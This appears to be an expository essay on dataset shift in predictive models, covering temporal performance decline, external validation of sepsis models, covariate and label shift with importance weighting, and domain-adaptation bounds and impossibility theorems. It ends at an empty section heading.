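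AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model doubled all its risk estimates, the AUROC would stay the same, although the estimates would be badly wrong. The AUROC also stays the same under pure label shift, when only the share of patients who die changes.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five data sets with dates attached and defined six prediction tasks on them. They trained models on the earlier years, then tested them on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later ones. With ordinary training, the results were:

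| Task | Same years as training | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from American school yearbook photographs | 98.0% correct | 79.5% correct |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% correct | 61.3% correct |
| Death in hospital | AUROC 0.909 | AUROC 0.729 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% correct | 70.4% correct |
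| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8% correct | 45.9% correct |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, though the drop in the six rows above averages about 15% of the original score. The researchers also tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

These results show that large declines happen in quite different fields and that the remedies available in 2022 were unreliable. They do not measure how often models decline, because Yao and colleagues only accepted data sets on which performance fell substantially. They also do not test Hand's comparison, since none of the 13 methods was a simple linear rule that could be compared with a complex one.

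In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four types of model, one of them linear, with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pairing, they picked a random launch date, trained the model on the preceding year and compared its error some time after launch with its error at launch. They repeated this many times with different launch dates and intervals, and found some form of decline in performance in 91% of the 128 pairings.

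The pattern varied widely. On one data set, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then broke down, while a linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate throughout. Stine had asked for this kind of example. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed, but the spread between good and bad results widened. Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons, and a neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

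If the data came from one unchanging distribution, a fixed model would have the same expected error on any later date. When its error grows systematically with age, something in the data must have changed, even if a plot of the outcomes looks steady, because the link between the inputs and the outcome can change without affecting that plot. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, partly because they had excluded data sets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their study does show that the same change can make one model much worse and barely affect another.

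### Outdated models and harder cases

A model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because the new cases are harder for any model, and the two causes require different responses. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle separate them in *Tracking Adaptation Time* by dividing the old model's accuracy on new data by the accuracy of a model trained on data from the new period. A ratio of 1 means that retraining on the new data would not improve accuracy.

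They applied this to the yearbook photographs from *Wild-Time*. Around 1970, one model was about 99% accurate on photographs from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones. The ratio was about 90%, so a freshly trained model would have reached about 86% on the later photographs. On these figures, a fresh model would also have lost about 13 of the 22 points, and the other 9 or so were due to the model's age. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the photographs had become more varied and that the two groups looked more alike.

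A model trained on a single period may do badly because that period has few examples, and the calculation would then count a shortage of data as difficulty. This could happen here, since the roughly 33,000 usable yearbook photographs are spread over 84 years. The ratio is still more informative than the raw fall in accuracy.

The same ambiguity affects Hand's first experiment. The bank's later customers may have been harder to judge, in which case even a new rule would have done worse on them than the original rule did at the start. This problem affects the comparison between the tree and the linear rule less, because both were applied to the same customers.

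### Whether complex models still lose their lead

Machine learning researchers long compared methods on randomly split data, which cannot show whether the better method stays better on later data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 data sets from existing benchmarks for tabular data. After they set aside those with other faults, 53 remained that had probably changed over time, but only 15 of these had the dates needed to split them into earlier and later parts.

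Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight large data sets from industry, on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times, and divided each by date into training and test cases. One of the leading methods was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. In most of the data sets, XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks was smaller when the test cases came later than the training cases than when the division was random. They suspect that random division had helped XGBoost by letting it train on cases from the same weeks as the test cases, which is not possible in real use.

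That resembles the fading lead in Hand's experiment, but neural networks are hardly simple by Hand's standards. XGBoost kept its advantage over a linear model on the later data in all eight data sets. On loan defaults, the task closest to Hand's, its AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.817 for the linear model. On Russian house prices, though, the linear model had a smaller error than several of the neural networks and a random forest, which, like XGBoost, combines trees.

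The way modellers divide the earlier data into training and validation parts can also affect performance on later data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports an experiment on the same eight data sets in which only this division changed, and performance changed with it. A complex model that does badly on later data may therefore have been chosen badly, as Friedman had warned.

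A test closer to Hand's comes from the Danish lender Nykredit. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) built three models to predict which Nykredit borrowers would default within a year. They fitted the models to data on 129,789 borrowers from 2017 to 2019, then applied them unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024. The simplest model was logistic regression, a linear method that produces probabilities and is the industry standard. It and the second model, XGBoost, used monthly summaries. The third, a "functional" version of logistic regression, used the daily movements in a borrower's accounts.

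| Model | AUROC, 2017–2019 | AUROC, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Functional logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.890 |

All three declined by about 0.01 or less, and the order stayed the same. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.0038 to 0.0029, the direction Hand would predict. But the lead was already tiny, and Brunholm and colleagues did not test whether it was more than chance.

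The functional model's lead over ordinary logistic regression was statistically significant in both periods. The lead came mostly from the daily data, since the same model scored only 0.892 in the first period with only month-end figures. Hand had suggested in the rejoinder that adding informative inputs would usually help more than changing the method, and this was true at Nykredit for years.

Whether the models got worse in the later period depends on the measure. They became slightly worse at ranking borrowers, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, improved for all three. Defaults were probably rarer then, which makes a low Brier score easier to achieve.

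The largest recent comparison is *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 11 models and 142 data sets. The newest models were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions about a new table without further training. These models did poorly on large tables in general. They also seemed to struggle on data sets split by time, but 57% of those had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers allowed for size, splitting by time made no significant difference to the best foundation model's rank.

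*Beyond IID* also gives an example of when to divide data by time. One analyst looks for fraud among past transactions, and another wants to block fraud as it happens. They may have identical data, but the first can test a model on a random sample, because the cases to be judged come from the same period as the training cases. The second has to test on later transactions, because a random sample would overstate the model's performance.

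The recent evidence supports a weaker version of Hand's view. Leads measured on randomly divided data often shrink on later data, and the ranking of methods can change. But the best complex methods have usually kept some advantage over linear ones, so the passage of time alone is not a good reason to reject them. A lender can train both kinds of method on old records and test them on newer ones to see whether the advantage lasts.

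### Waiting for the outcomes

The delay that spoiled the tree's advantage remains even with better methods, because lenders still have to wait to learn who repays. Meanwhile, they can mistake a recent loan for a good one. If 2% of last year's borrowers have defaulted so far, compared with 5% of those who borrowed seven years ago, the new borrowers may be safer, or they may just have had less time to default.

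The usual correction uses the timing of defaults in older groups. If 40% of their defaults came in the first year, then a default rate of 2% after one year points to about 5% in the end, the same as in the older groups. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) studies such corrections for estimating default rates over seven years. It finds that correcting for the age of the loans matters, but that trying to learn how quickly a particular young group is defaulting rarely helps. The timing of defaults also drifts, so a group's first months provide little reliable information about it. The correction therefore replaces the assumption that borrowers default as often as before with the assumption that they default at the same pace.

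How long a lender waits to learn a loan's outcome depends on the loan's term. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a lender whose loans run from seven days to two years. The lender learns the outcome of a seven-day loan while the pool of applicants is still much the same. One large Kenyan bank updates its behavioural models every month, while the lender with the seven-day loans updates its models less regularly and relies more on its basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

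### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Moving a model to another place raises the same problem. Hand warned against assuming that hospitals treat similar patients, because age, income, local services and severity of illness all affect who arrives. In *Beyond IID*, the foundation models did worse relative to other models when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for size.

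The Epic Sepsis Model performed worse in a test at one hospital system than its developer had reported. Epic supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, and its model estimates which inpatients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

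Different patients could explain the gap, but so could a different definition of sepsis. Epic had developed the model to predict sepsis as recorded in hospitals' billing, whereas Wong and colleagues identified cases mainly from clinical criteria. Doctors overlook some cases of sepsis, and those cases never appear in the bills. A patient with the same measurements could therefore count as a case in Michigan but not in Epic's data. This change of definition may account for some of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures, but the two sets of results are not enough to determine how much.

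A comparison that uses one definition throughout can better isolate the effect of differences between patients. Lyons and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison across nine hospitals in a single American network and found that the model's performance still varied. It was worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. One plausible reason is that patients who are already very ill may have abnormal measurements with or without sepsis.

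A model's measured performance also depends on which of its predictions are counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested the model at Michigan again, with different cutoff times for predictions. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect a serious infection. The model was much better at recognising patients whose doctors were already concerned than at alerting doctors to new ones. All three calculations used the same patients at the same hospital, so a change in timing alone can produce a larger difference than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

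A meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The Michigan result was therefore not an outlier, but the studies used different definitions and cut-off times, so their average does not predict the result in any particular hospital.

Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold can improve the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but it cannot raise the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Changing that ranking requires changing the model. Epic later released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. The figures above apply only to the original model.

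### A model that travelled well

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, however, performed well despite a change of population. Duke is a large academic centre in North Carolina, and researchers tested the model on about 205,000 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

The two sets of results come from different settings, so they don't show that Duke built a better model, though it may have. Sepsis Watch was designed for and tested in emergency departments, so the new patients had at least arrived in the same way as the old ones. The Michigan study concerned people admitted to hospital, who are harder to tell apart.

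A model's AUROC can rise when the mix of patients changes, even if the model stays the same and is no better at difficult comparisons. Suppose a model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it in 63% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.63. If people with sprained ankles replace half of the patients without sepsis, and the model always scores them below the patients with sepsis, the AUROC rises to 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.82. If they replace nine in ten, it rises to about 0.96.

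Easier patients may explain the success of Sepsis Watch, but the definition of sepsis, the timing of the predictions and the quality of the model could also have contributed. Only a test of both models on the same patients would separate these explanations. The published AUROCs are a poor substitute for that test, so a hospital choosing between the models would need to run both on its own recent records, with one definition of sepsis, and count only the predictions that came early enough to change a patient's treatment.

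## Assuming that only one part of the data changes

A hospital that buys a model usually has its own patients' measurements long before it has their outcomes. It can still estimate the model's error on these patients if it assumes that only one part of the distribution differs from the training data, which lets it use old outcomes in place of the missing ones. If that assumption is false, the estimate will be wrong, and the hospital often can't detect the mistake from the data it has.

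### Two ways to split a distribution

Let *x* stand for a case's inputs and *y* for its outcome. The distribution consists of the probabilities P(*x*, *y*) of every combination, and we can write each of them as a product in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

In a doctor's waiting room, the share of people who have both a cough and flu is the share who cough times the share of coughers who have flu. It is also the share who have flu times the share of flu patients who cough. Covariate shift and label shift each keep one of these factors fixed:

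| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*), the mix of inputs | P(*y* given *x*) |
| Label shift | P(*y*), the proportions of the outcomes | P(*x* given *y*) |
| Conditional shift | P(*y* given *x*) | Nothing in particular |

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the last of these semantic shift and defines it as a change in P(*y* given *x*), whether or not the mix of inputs also changes.

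The categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(*y* given *x*) as well, since a cough is more likely to mean flu during an epidemic. But that change depends only on the new proportions of the outcomes, so anyone who knows them can correct for it. A single change can also be both covariate shift and label shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. If every soft mango were good and every hard one bad, a stall that began selling more soft mangoes would change the mix of inputs and the share of good fruit, but neither conditional probability.

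Which assumption is plausible depends on how the data arise. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the inputs as common in computer vision, because people label different images consistently. It describes changes in P(*y* given *x*) as common in tabular data, because the tables leave out relevant variables.

For example, a model predicts heart disease from age alone. Among 60-year-olds in one town, 20% smoke. The smokers have a 30% risk and the others a 10% risk, so the average risk at 60 is 14%. In a second town, half of the 60-year-olds smoke, so the average risk is 20%. The disease works the same way in both towns, but P(*y* given *x*) differs because *x* contains only age. If the records included smoking, the same difference between the towns would be covariate shift. Whether it is reasonable to assume covariate shift therefore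 depends partly on what someone chose to record.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Take a finished model that is wrong with probability *e*(*x*) on cases with inputs *x*. This probability depends only on the model's prediction for *x* and on P(*y* given *x*), so under covariate shift it is the same in training and deployment. Let P(*x*) be the training distribution of the inputs and Q(*x*) the deployment distribution. The deployment error is the average of *e*(*x*) over deployment inputs. Multiplying and dividing by P(*x*) turns it into an average over training inputs:

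deployment error = Σ Q(*x*) × *e*(*x*) = Σ P(*x*) × [Q(*x*) / P(*x*)] × *e*(*x*)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. It is above 1 for inputs that are more common in deployment than in training, and below 1 for inputs that are less common. A tester adds up the weights of the held-out cases that the model gets wrong and divides by the total number of held-out cases. The tester needs outcomes from the training distribution, but only inputs from deployment.

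*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. According to *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026), the method remains a predominant approach to covariate shift, and statisticians faced this problem long before it had a name in machine learning. For example, if some people leave a survey question blank, those who answered it may differ from the population in age but resemble other people of their own age.

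Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones:

| Group | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 5% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |

Of 1,000 held-out patients, 800 are young and 200 are old. The model misjudges 40 in each group, so its measured error is 8%. With young patients weighted by 0.5 and old patients by 3, the errors count as 40 × 0.5 + 40 × 3 = 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. A direct calculation gives the same expected error in deployment, where 40% of patients are young and 60% are old: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The error rises because more of the patients are old, while the error rate within each age group stays the same.

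The weighted estimate is less precise than an ordinary one because a few cases count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025) connects to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, this is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500. The 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones, and the margin from Hoeffding's inequality widens from 4.3 to 6.1 percentage points.

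Collecting more data helps much only if the data come from the underrepresented group. Another 10,000 young patients would raise the effective sample size from 500 to only about 551, but another 200 old patients would raise it to about 909.

The loss becomes severe as the group that matters in deployment gets rarer in training. In the table below, old patients always make up 60% of deployment:

| Old patients among 1,000 held-out cases | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Margin at 95% confidence |
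|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1,000 | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | 3 | 500 | ±6.1 points |
| 50 | 12 | 136 | ±11.7 points |
| 10 | 60 | 28 | ±25.8 points |
| 0 | undefined | none | none |

In the last row the method fails, because the weight for old patients would be 0.6 divided by zero. A program that skips the missing group gives the young patients a weight of 0.4 and reports an error of 0.4 × 5% = 2%, as if the model made no errors on old patients. If the program also rescales the weights to average 1, it reports 5%, as if the model had the same error rate on old patients as on young ones. The true error could be between 2% and 62%, and reweighting the young patients cannot narrow that range.

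Importance weighting therefore needs a second assumption besides covariate shift, called overlap or sufficient support. Every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have some minimum probability in training. Johansson and colleagues note that this assumption typically fails in modern problems in which each input has many variables. For example, two datasets can easily cover the same age groups, but two collections of photographs have hardly any images in common.

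### Estimating and limiting the weights

In practice, the true weights have to be estimated. Counting the patients in each group is enough when there are only two age groups, but with hundreds of input variables, a common approach is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier correctly puts the chance that a patient came from deployment at 75%, the patient's weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

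Estimated weights are sometimes better than the true ones. Suppose that by luck the 1,000 held-out patients include 220 old ones instead of 200. With the true weights of 0.5 and 3, the extra old patients raise the estimated error from 14% to about 15.2%. If the tester calculates the weights from the actual proportions in the sample, the estimate returns to 14%.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports the same effect for conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of outcomes meant to include the right one with a chosen frequency. In simulations with 2,000 held-out cases, estimating the weights from a separate sample of training inputs always made the results more variable than using the true weights. Estimating them from the inputs of the held-out cases did not make the results more variable when there were as many deployment inputs as held-out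 cases. With four times as many deployment inputs, the results varied less than with the true weights. The shifts were simple enough to describe with a single number, so the finding may not apply to photographs or long medical records.

Testers can also limit the largest weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the average squared weight controls how much the weighted error can vary, and uses this to justify clipping, which caps the weights, and tempering, which shrinks the differences between them. Both reduce noise but introduce a systematic error. In the example with young and old patients, a cap of 2 raises the effective sample size from 500 to 640, but the estimated error, after dividing by the new total weight, falls from 14% to 12.5%, which is too low.

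### Label shift and a screening test

Covariate shift is an unnatural assumption for many diagnoses. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts from the fact that diseases cause symptoms. If a disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms, as in a flu epidemic, the result is label shift.

A screening test gives an alarm for 90% of ill people (a sensitivity of 0.9) and no alarm for 90% of healthy people (a specificity of 0.9). At first, 10% of people are ill. Among 1,000 people, the test gives 90 correct alarms for the 100 who are ill and 90 false alarms for the 900 who are healthy. The alarm rate is 18%, and half of the alarms are correct.

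Later the alarm rate rises to 34%, and nobody yet knows which of the new alarms are right. Under label shift the sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so the only unknown is the new share of ill people, π:

0.9 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π) = 0.34

The solution is π = 0.3. Among 1,000 people there are now 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of alarms are correct. Doctors can trust an alarm more than before, although the test has not changed.

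Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation to any number of outcomes. They use labelled training data to measure how often a classifier gives each answer for each true outcome, and record the results in a table called the confusion matrix. They then calculate which proportions of outcomes would produce the answers seen in deployment. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as only one set of proportions fits those answers. For the screening test, this condition fails only if ill and healthy people trigger alarms equally often, because the alarm rate then doesn't depend on how many people are ill.

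A weak classifier still makes the estimate imprecise. For the test above, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate becomes an error of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 points in the estimated share of ill people. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the same error would grow to 10 points. With 1,000 people, Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points on the alarm rate would then leave the estimate uncertain by 43 points either way.

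Once the new proportions are known, correcting individual predictions is easy. The odds of illness are the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy. Before the change, the odds were 1 to 9 in the population and 1 to 1 after an alarm. The change multiplied the population odds by about 3.86, to 3 to 7. The odds after an alarm rise by the same factor, to about 3.86 to 1, which is a 79% chance of illness.

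All of this assumes that the test still works as it used to. Suppose instead that the share of ill people stayed at 10% but the specificity fell to 0.72, perhaps because a harmless cold going around can also trigger the test. Among 1,000 people, there would then be 90 correct alarms and 252 false ones. The alarm rate is again 34%, but only 26% of the alarms are correct.

Covariate shift gives yet another answer. If the alarm is the only input, covariate shift means that an alarm is right as often as before and that a negative result is too:

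| Explanation | Share of people ill | Alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation before the change | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Label shift | 30% | 34% | 79% |
| Covariate shift | 18% | 34% | 50% |
| Specificity falls to 0.72 | 10% | 34% | 26% |

The alarm rate alone cannot show which explanation is true, even with a larger sample of alarms. The distinction matters because a hospital needs more beds if there is an epidemic, but a better test if the current one is failing.

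Some observations would contradict label shift. Whatever the share of ill people, this test should give alarms for between 10% and 90% of everyone, so an alarm rate of 5% would mean that the test had changed or that the old figures were wrong. Statistical tests on unlabelled data extend this idea, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that predict exactly the same data. A small number of outcomes is much more informative. If the hospital checks 100 randomly chosen alarms with a definitive test, the margin of error is 13.6 points, easily small enough to tell 79% from 26%.

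### How much similarity is enough

People who use importance weighting or label-shift correction assume that part of the distribution stays exactly the same. A different approach is to let everything change a little and ask how bad the result can be. The best-known answer is the bound by Ben-David and his collaborators, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, state for problems with two possible outcomes. For any rule *h* in the class of candidate rules:

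deployment error of *h* ≤ training-distribution error of *h* + ½*d* + λ

The divergence *d* compares the training inputs with the deployment inputs. Two rules in the class may disagree more often on one set than on the other, and ½*d* is the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the error of the best single rule on the training distribution plus its error in deployment, where the best rule is the one with the lowest total.

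The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint rule *h*\*.

1. If *h* is wrong about a deployment case, then either *h*\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So the deployment error of *h* is at most the deployment error of *h*\* plus the rate at which they disagree in deployment.
2. By the definition of *d*, they disagree at most ½*d* more often in deployment than in training.
3. When they disagree on a training case, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training-distribution errors.

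Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to separate training inputs from deployment inputs, and ½*d* is then 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two groups. With the young and old patients, the best classifier assigns all old patients to deployment and all young patients to training. It misclassifies the 20% of training patients who are old and the 40% of deployment patients who are young, so ½*d* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

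The bound can be very loose. Suppose the model in that example is also the best joint rule, with errors of 8% and 14%, so λ is 22%. Then the bound on the deployment error is 8% + 40% + 22% = 70%, five times the true value of 14%. The estimate of *d* also depends on the classifier. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two samples that no straight line separates but a curved boundary separates fairly well. A richer class of rules can therefore make the same two populations look further apart.

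Because λ depends on deployment outcomes, the question is whether a cleverer algorithm, or the assumption of covariate shift, could make the term unnecessary.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift cannot replace either of two other conditions, a small divergence between the training and deployment inputs and a small joint error for the best rule. By the bound, those two conditions together guarantee success if the algorithm has enough training data. If covariate shift is combined with only one of them, there is no such guarantee. For any algorithm, and any number of training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, there is then a situation in which the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

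A road with 1,000 houses, odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other, illustrates the idea behind the proof. An insurer wants to predict floods for the even-numbered houses but has records only for the odd-numbered ones, none of which has ever flooded. The only input is the house number, and each candidate rule predicts floods for all houses numbered below some threshold and none for the rest.

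Covariate shift holds because each house number has the same tendency to flood in training and deployment. The divergence is also tiny, because two of these rules disagree about a stretch of consecutive house numbers, and any such stretch contains nearly the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones. The shares differ by at most one house in 500.

But the even-numbered side may lie along a river. Perhaps all of those houses flood, or perhaps none do. The insurer has the same data in both cases, so any algorithm must be wrong about at least half of those houses in one of the two cases, as with the soft green mangoes.

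The insurer's situation is more worrying than the shopper's, though, because the shopper could see that the new mangoes looked different, whereas no rule in the insurer's class can tell the two sides of the road apart. The insurer also needs a low joint error. If the even side floods, every candidate rule does badly on one side or the other, and the insurer cannot know this without flood records from the even side.

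Covariate shift and a low joint error are not enough either. Suppose instead that the odd side of the road makes up only 1% of a large training set, and the even side makes up all of the deployment data. If the class contains rules that treat this road separately, one of them is right about the even side and wrong about at most an extra 1% of the training cases. A good joint rule therefore exists whether or not the even side floods, but the insurer cannot tell which rule it is.

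These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that adapting a model to new data will work, but they do not show that it usually fails, and Ben-David and colleagues say that it works in practice. The theorems also do not contradict the formula for importance weighting, because that formula requires the training and deployment inputs to overlap, and in the road example they do not. Giving each even-numbered house a tiny chance of appearing in the training data would formally restore overlap, but a sample of realistic size would probably still contain no such house.

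The same paper gives one example in which reweighting the training data fixes a model, then another in which it ruins the model. In the first, a road has 100 houses, of which numbers 1 to 85 flood, 86 to 95 do not, and 96 to 100 do. The training data cover the whole road, but the model is deployed only on the last five houses. Ordinary training picks the rule that predicts floods only up to number 85, since it is wrong about just 5% of the houses. Those are the five houses in deployment, so its deployment error is 100%. Reweighting makes only those five count in training, and the resulting rule correctly predicts that they all flood.

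Now suppose someone has built a wall around the last five houses since the records were made, so they no longer flood. The ordinary rule is right about all five, while the reweighted rule gets them all wrong. The wall breaks the covariate shift assumption. An algorithm receives the same records and house numbers with or without the wall, so it cannot detect the problem until someone observes whether the houses flood.

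### Making the inputs look alike

Researchers can measure the divergence between training and deployment inputs without knowing the outcomes, so many have tried to reduce it. They train a network to transform the inputs so that training and deployment cases become hard to tell apart, and then fit a rule to the transformed inputs. The transformation may discard information needed to predict the outcome.

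Johansson and colleagues give an example that can be restated with mangoes. In the training data, half of the mangoes are soft, green and good, and the other half are hard, red and bad. In deployment, half are soft and red and half are hard and green. Softness alone decides whether a mango is good. Half of the mangoes in each set are soft and half are green, so a network makes the two sets of inputs look identical whether it keeps only softness or only colour. Both networks also classify the training mangoes perfectly. In deployment, the rule based on softness is always right, while the rule based on colour is always wrong.

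Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a similar counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* and identified conditional shift as the cause. In the fruit example, good mangoes were green in training and are red in deployment. Looking only at colour turns a covariate shift in the original inputs into a conditional shift in the transformed ones. The transformation reduces *d* in the bound but can increase λ, which nobody can observe.

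### What stronger assumptions allow

Further assumptions make guarantees possible. One is a minimum weight ratio, which requires every region of inputs to have a share of the training data that is at least a fixed fraction of its share in deployment. For the young and old patients this fraction is one third, because old patients make up 20% of training and 60% of deployment. Another assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs rarely have different outcomes. Smoothness would rule out the insurer's worst case, in which neighbouring house numbers have sharply different outcomes. But it would be a bad assumption for a road with a river on one side, where outcomes could differ that much between neighbouring numbers.

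*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even with strong assumptions of this kind, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But the paper also describes settings in which learning succeeds with nearly the smallest possible amount of data. Most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are often much easier to collect than outcomes. The algorithm then needs only about as many labelled training cases as it would without a shift.

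A theorem in the survey by Redko and colleagues shows why unlabelled inputs can be necessary. For example, a treatment might help children and elderly people but not younger adults, and an algorithm might have to choose a rule with a single age cutoff. No such rule is right for all three groups. One clinic sees equal numbers of children and younger adults, and another sees equal numbers of younger adults and elderly people. A suitable rule exists for each clinic, but an algorithm without information about which clinic it is serving can be wrong about half of the patients. More training data will not help, but a list of the ages of the clinic's patients would show which rule to use.

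Even a few outcomes from deployment can help more than any of these assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse rules that minimise a weighted mixture of the errors on old and new labelled cases. When there are few new cases, including the old ones usually helps despite the shift. Past a certain number of new cases, the old ones only do harm. They estimate this number as roughly the complexity of the class of rules divided by the square of the total gap between the two distributions. A complexity of 20 and a gap of 0.2 would give 20 / 0.04 = 500 new cases. In an experiment on sentiment classification, a well-chosen mixture did better than using only old cases, using only new cases or weighting all cases equally.

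*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) examines how to measure conditional shift. It shows that the usual measure is not well defined if some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions. For example, if the training distribution never included house number 4, nobody can say how much the chance of flooding there has changed since training. The paper proposes a replacement that one can estimate from finite samples, though this still requires outcomes from both distributions. It also gives a bound that applies beyond problems with two outcomes.

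### A test with controlled shifts

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these remedies on selective predictors, which are systems that answer only when they are confident enough. A selective predictor's precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. The researchers used labelled data to set a threshold for answering, then required a statistical test to certify that precision met a target, which was 0.90 by default. The certificate is valid only if the deployment data have the same distribution as the data used for the test.

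The experiments on shift used CLINC, a public collection of short requests to a digital assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the tasks the assistant can do. The researchers trained five models and repeated each experiment 30 times per model.

To create label shift, they changed the share of out-of-scope requests. When it rose to 30%, the precision of a system with its old threshold fell to 0.753. The results with two kinds of correction were:

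| Method at 30% out of scope | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reweighting, with known proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighting with estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Exact reweighting therefore restored the precision, but the system answered fewer than half of the requests. This may be partly because it had less data. The researchers reweighted by discarding cases until the proportions matched. If 6.25% of the original requests were out of scope, as in their main evaluation pool, only about a fifth of the cases would remain. Reweighting with estimated proportions, which is closer to what a company could do in practice, missed the target of 0.90.

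To create conditional shift, the researchers turned some confident correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged. This design would make every weight based on the inputs equal to 1 on any data set, so such weights could not help. When the researchers changed 5% of the confident correct answers, new labels raised precision to 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. When they changed 10%, even a system with new labels failed the certification test every time and answered nothing.

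The researchers also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for change at 40 points. With a conditional shift of 2.5%, its detection rate within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%. Slow detection is to be expected, because by Hoeffding's formula, measuring an error rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 2,950 labelled cases, although a test designed for one particular change may need fewer. The system keeps answering in the meantime, and an eventual alarm does not undo the wrong answers that people have already received.

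## Assuming that the needed data will be available

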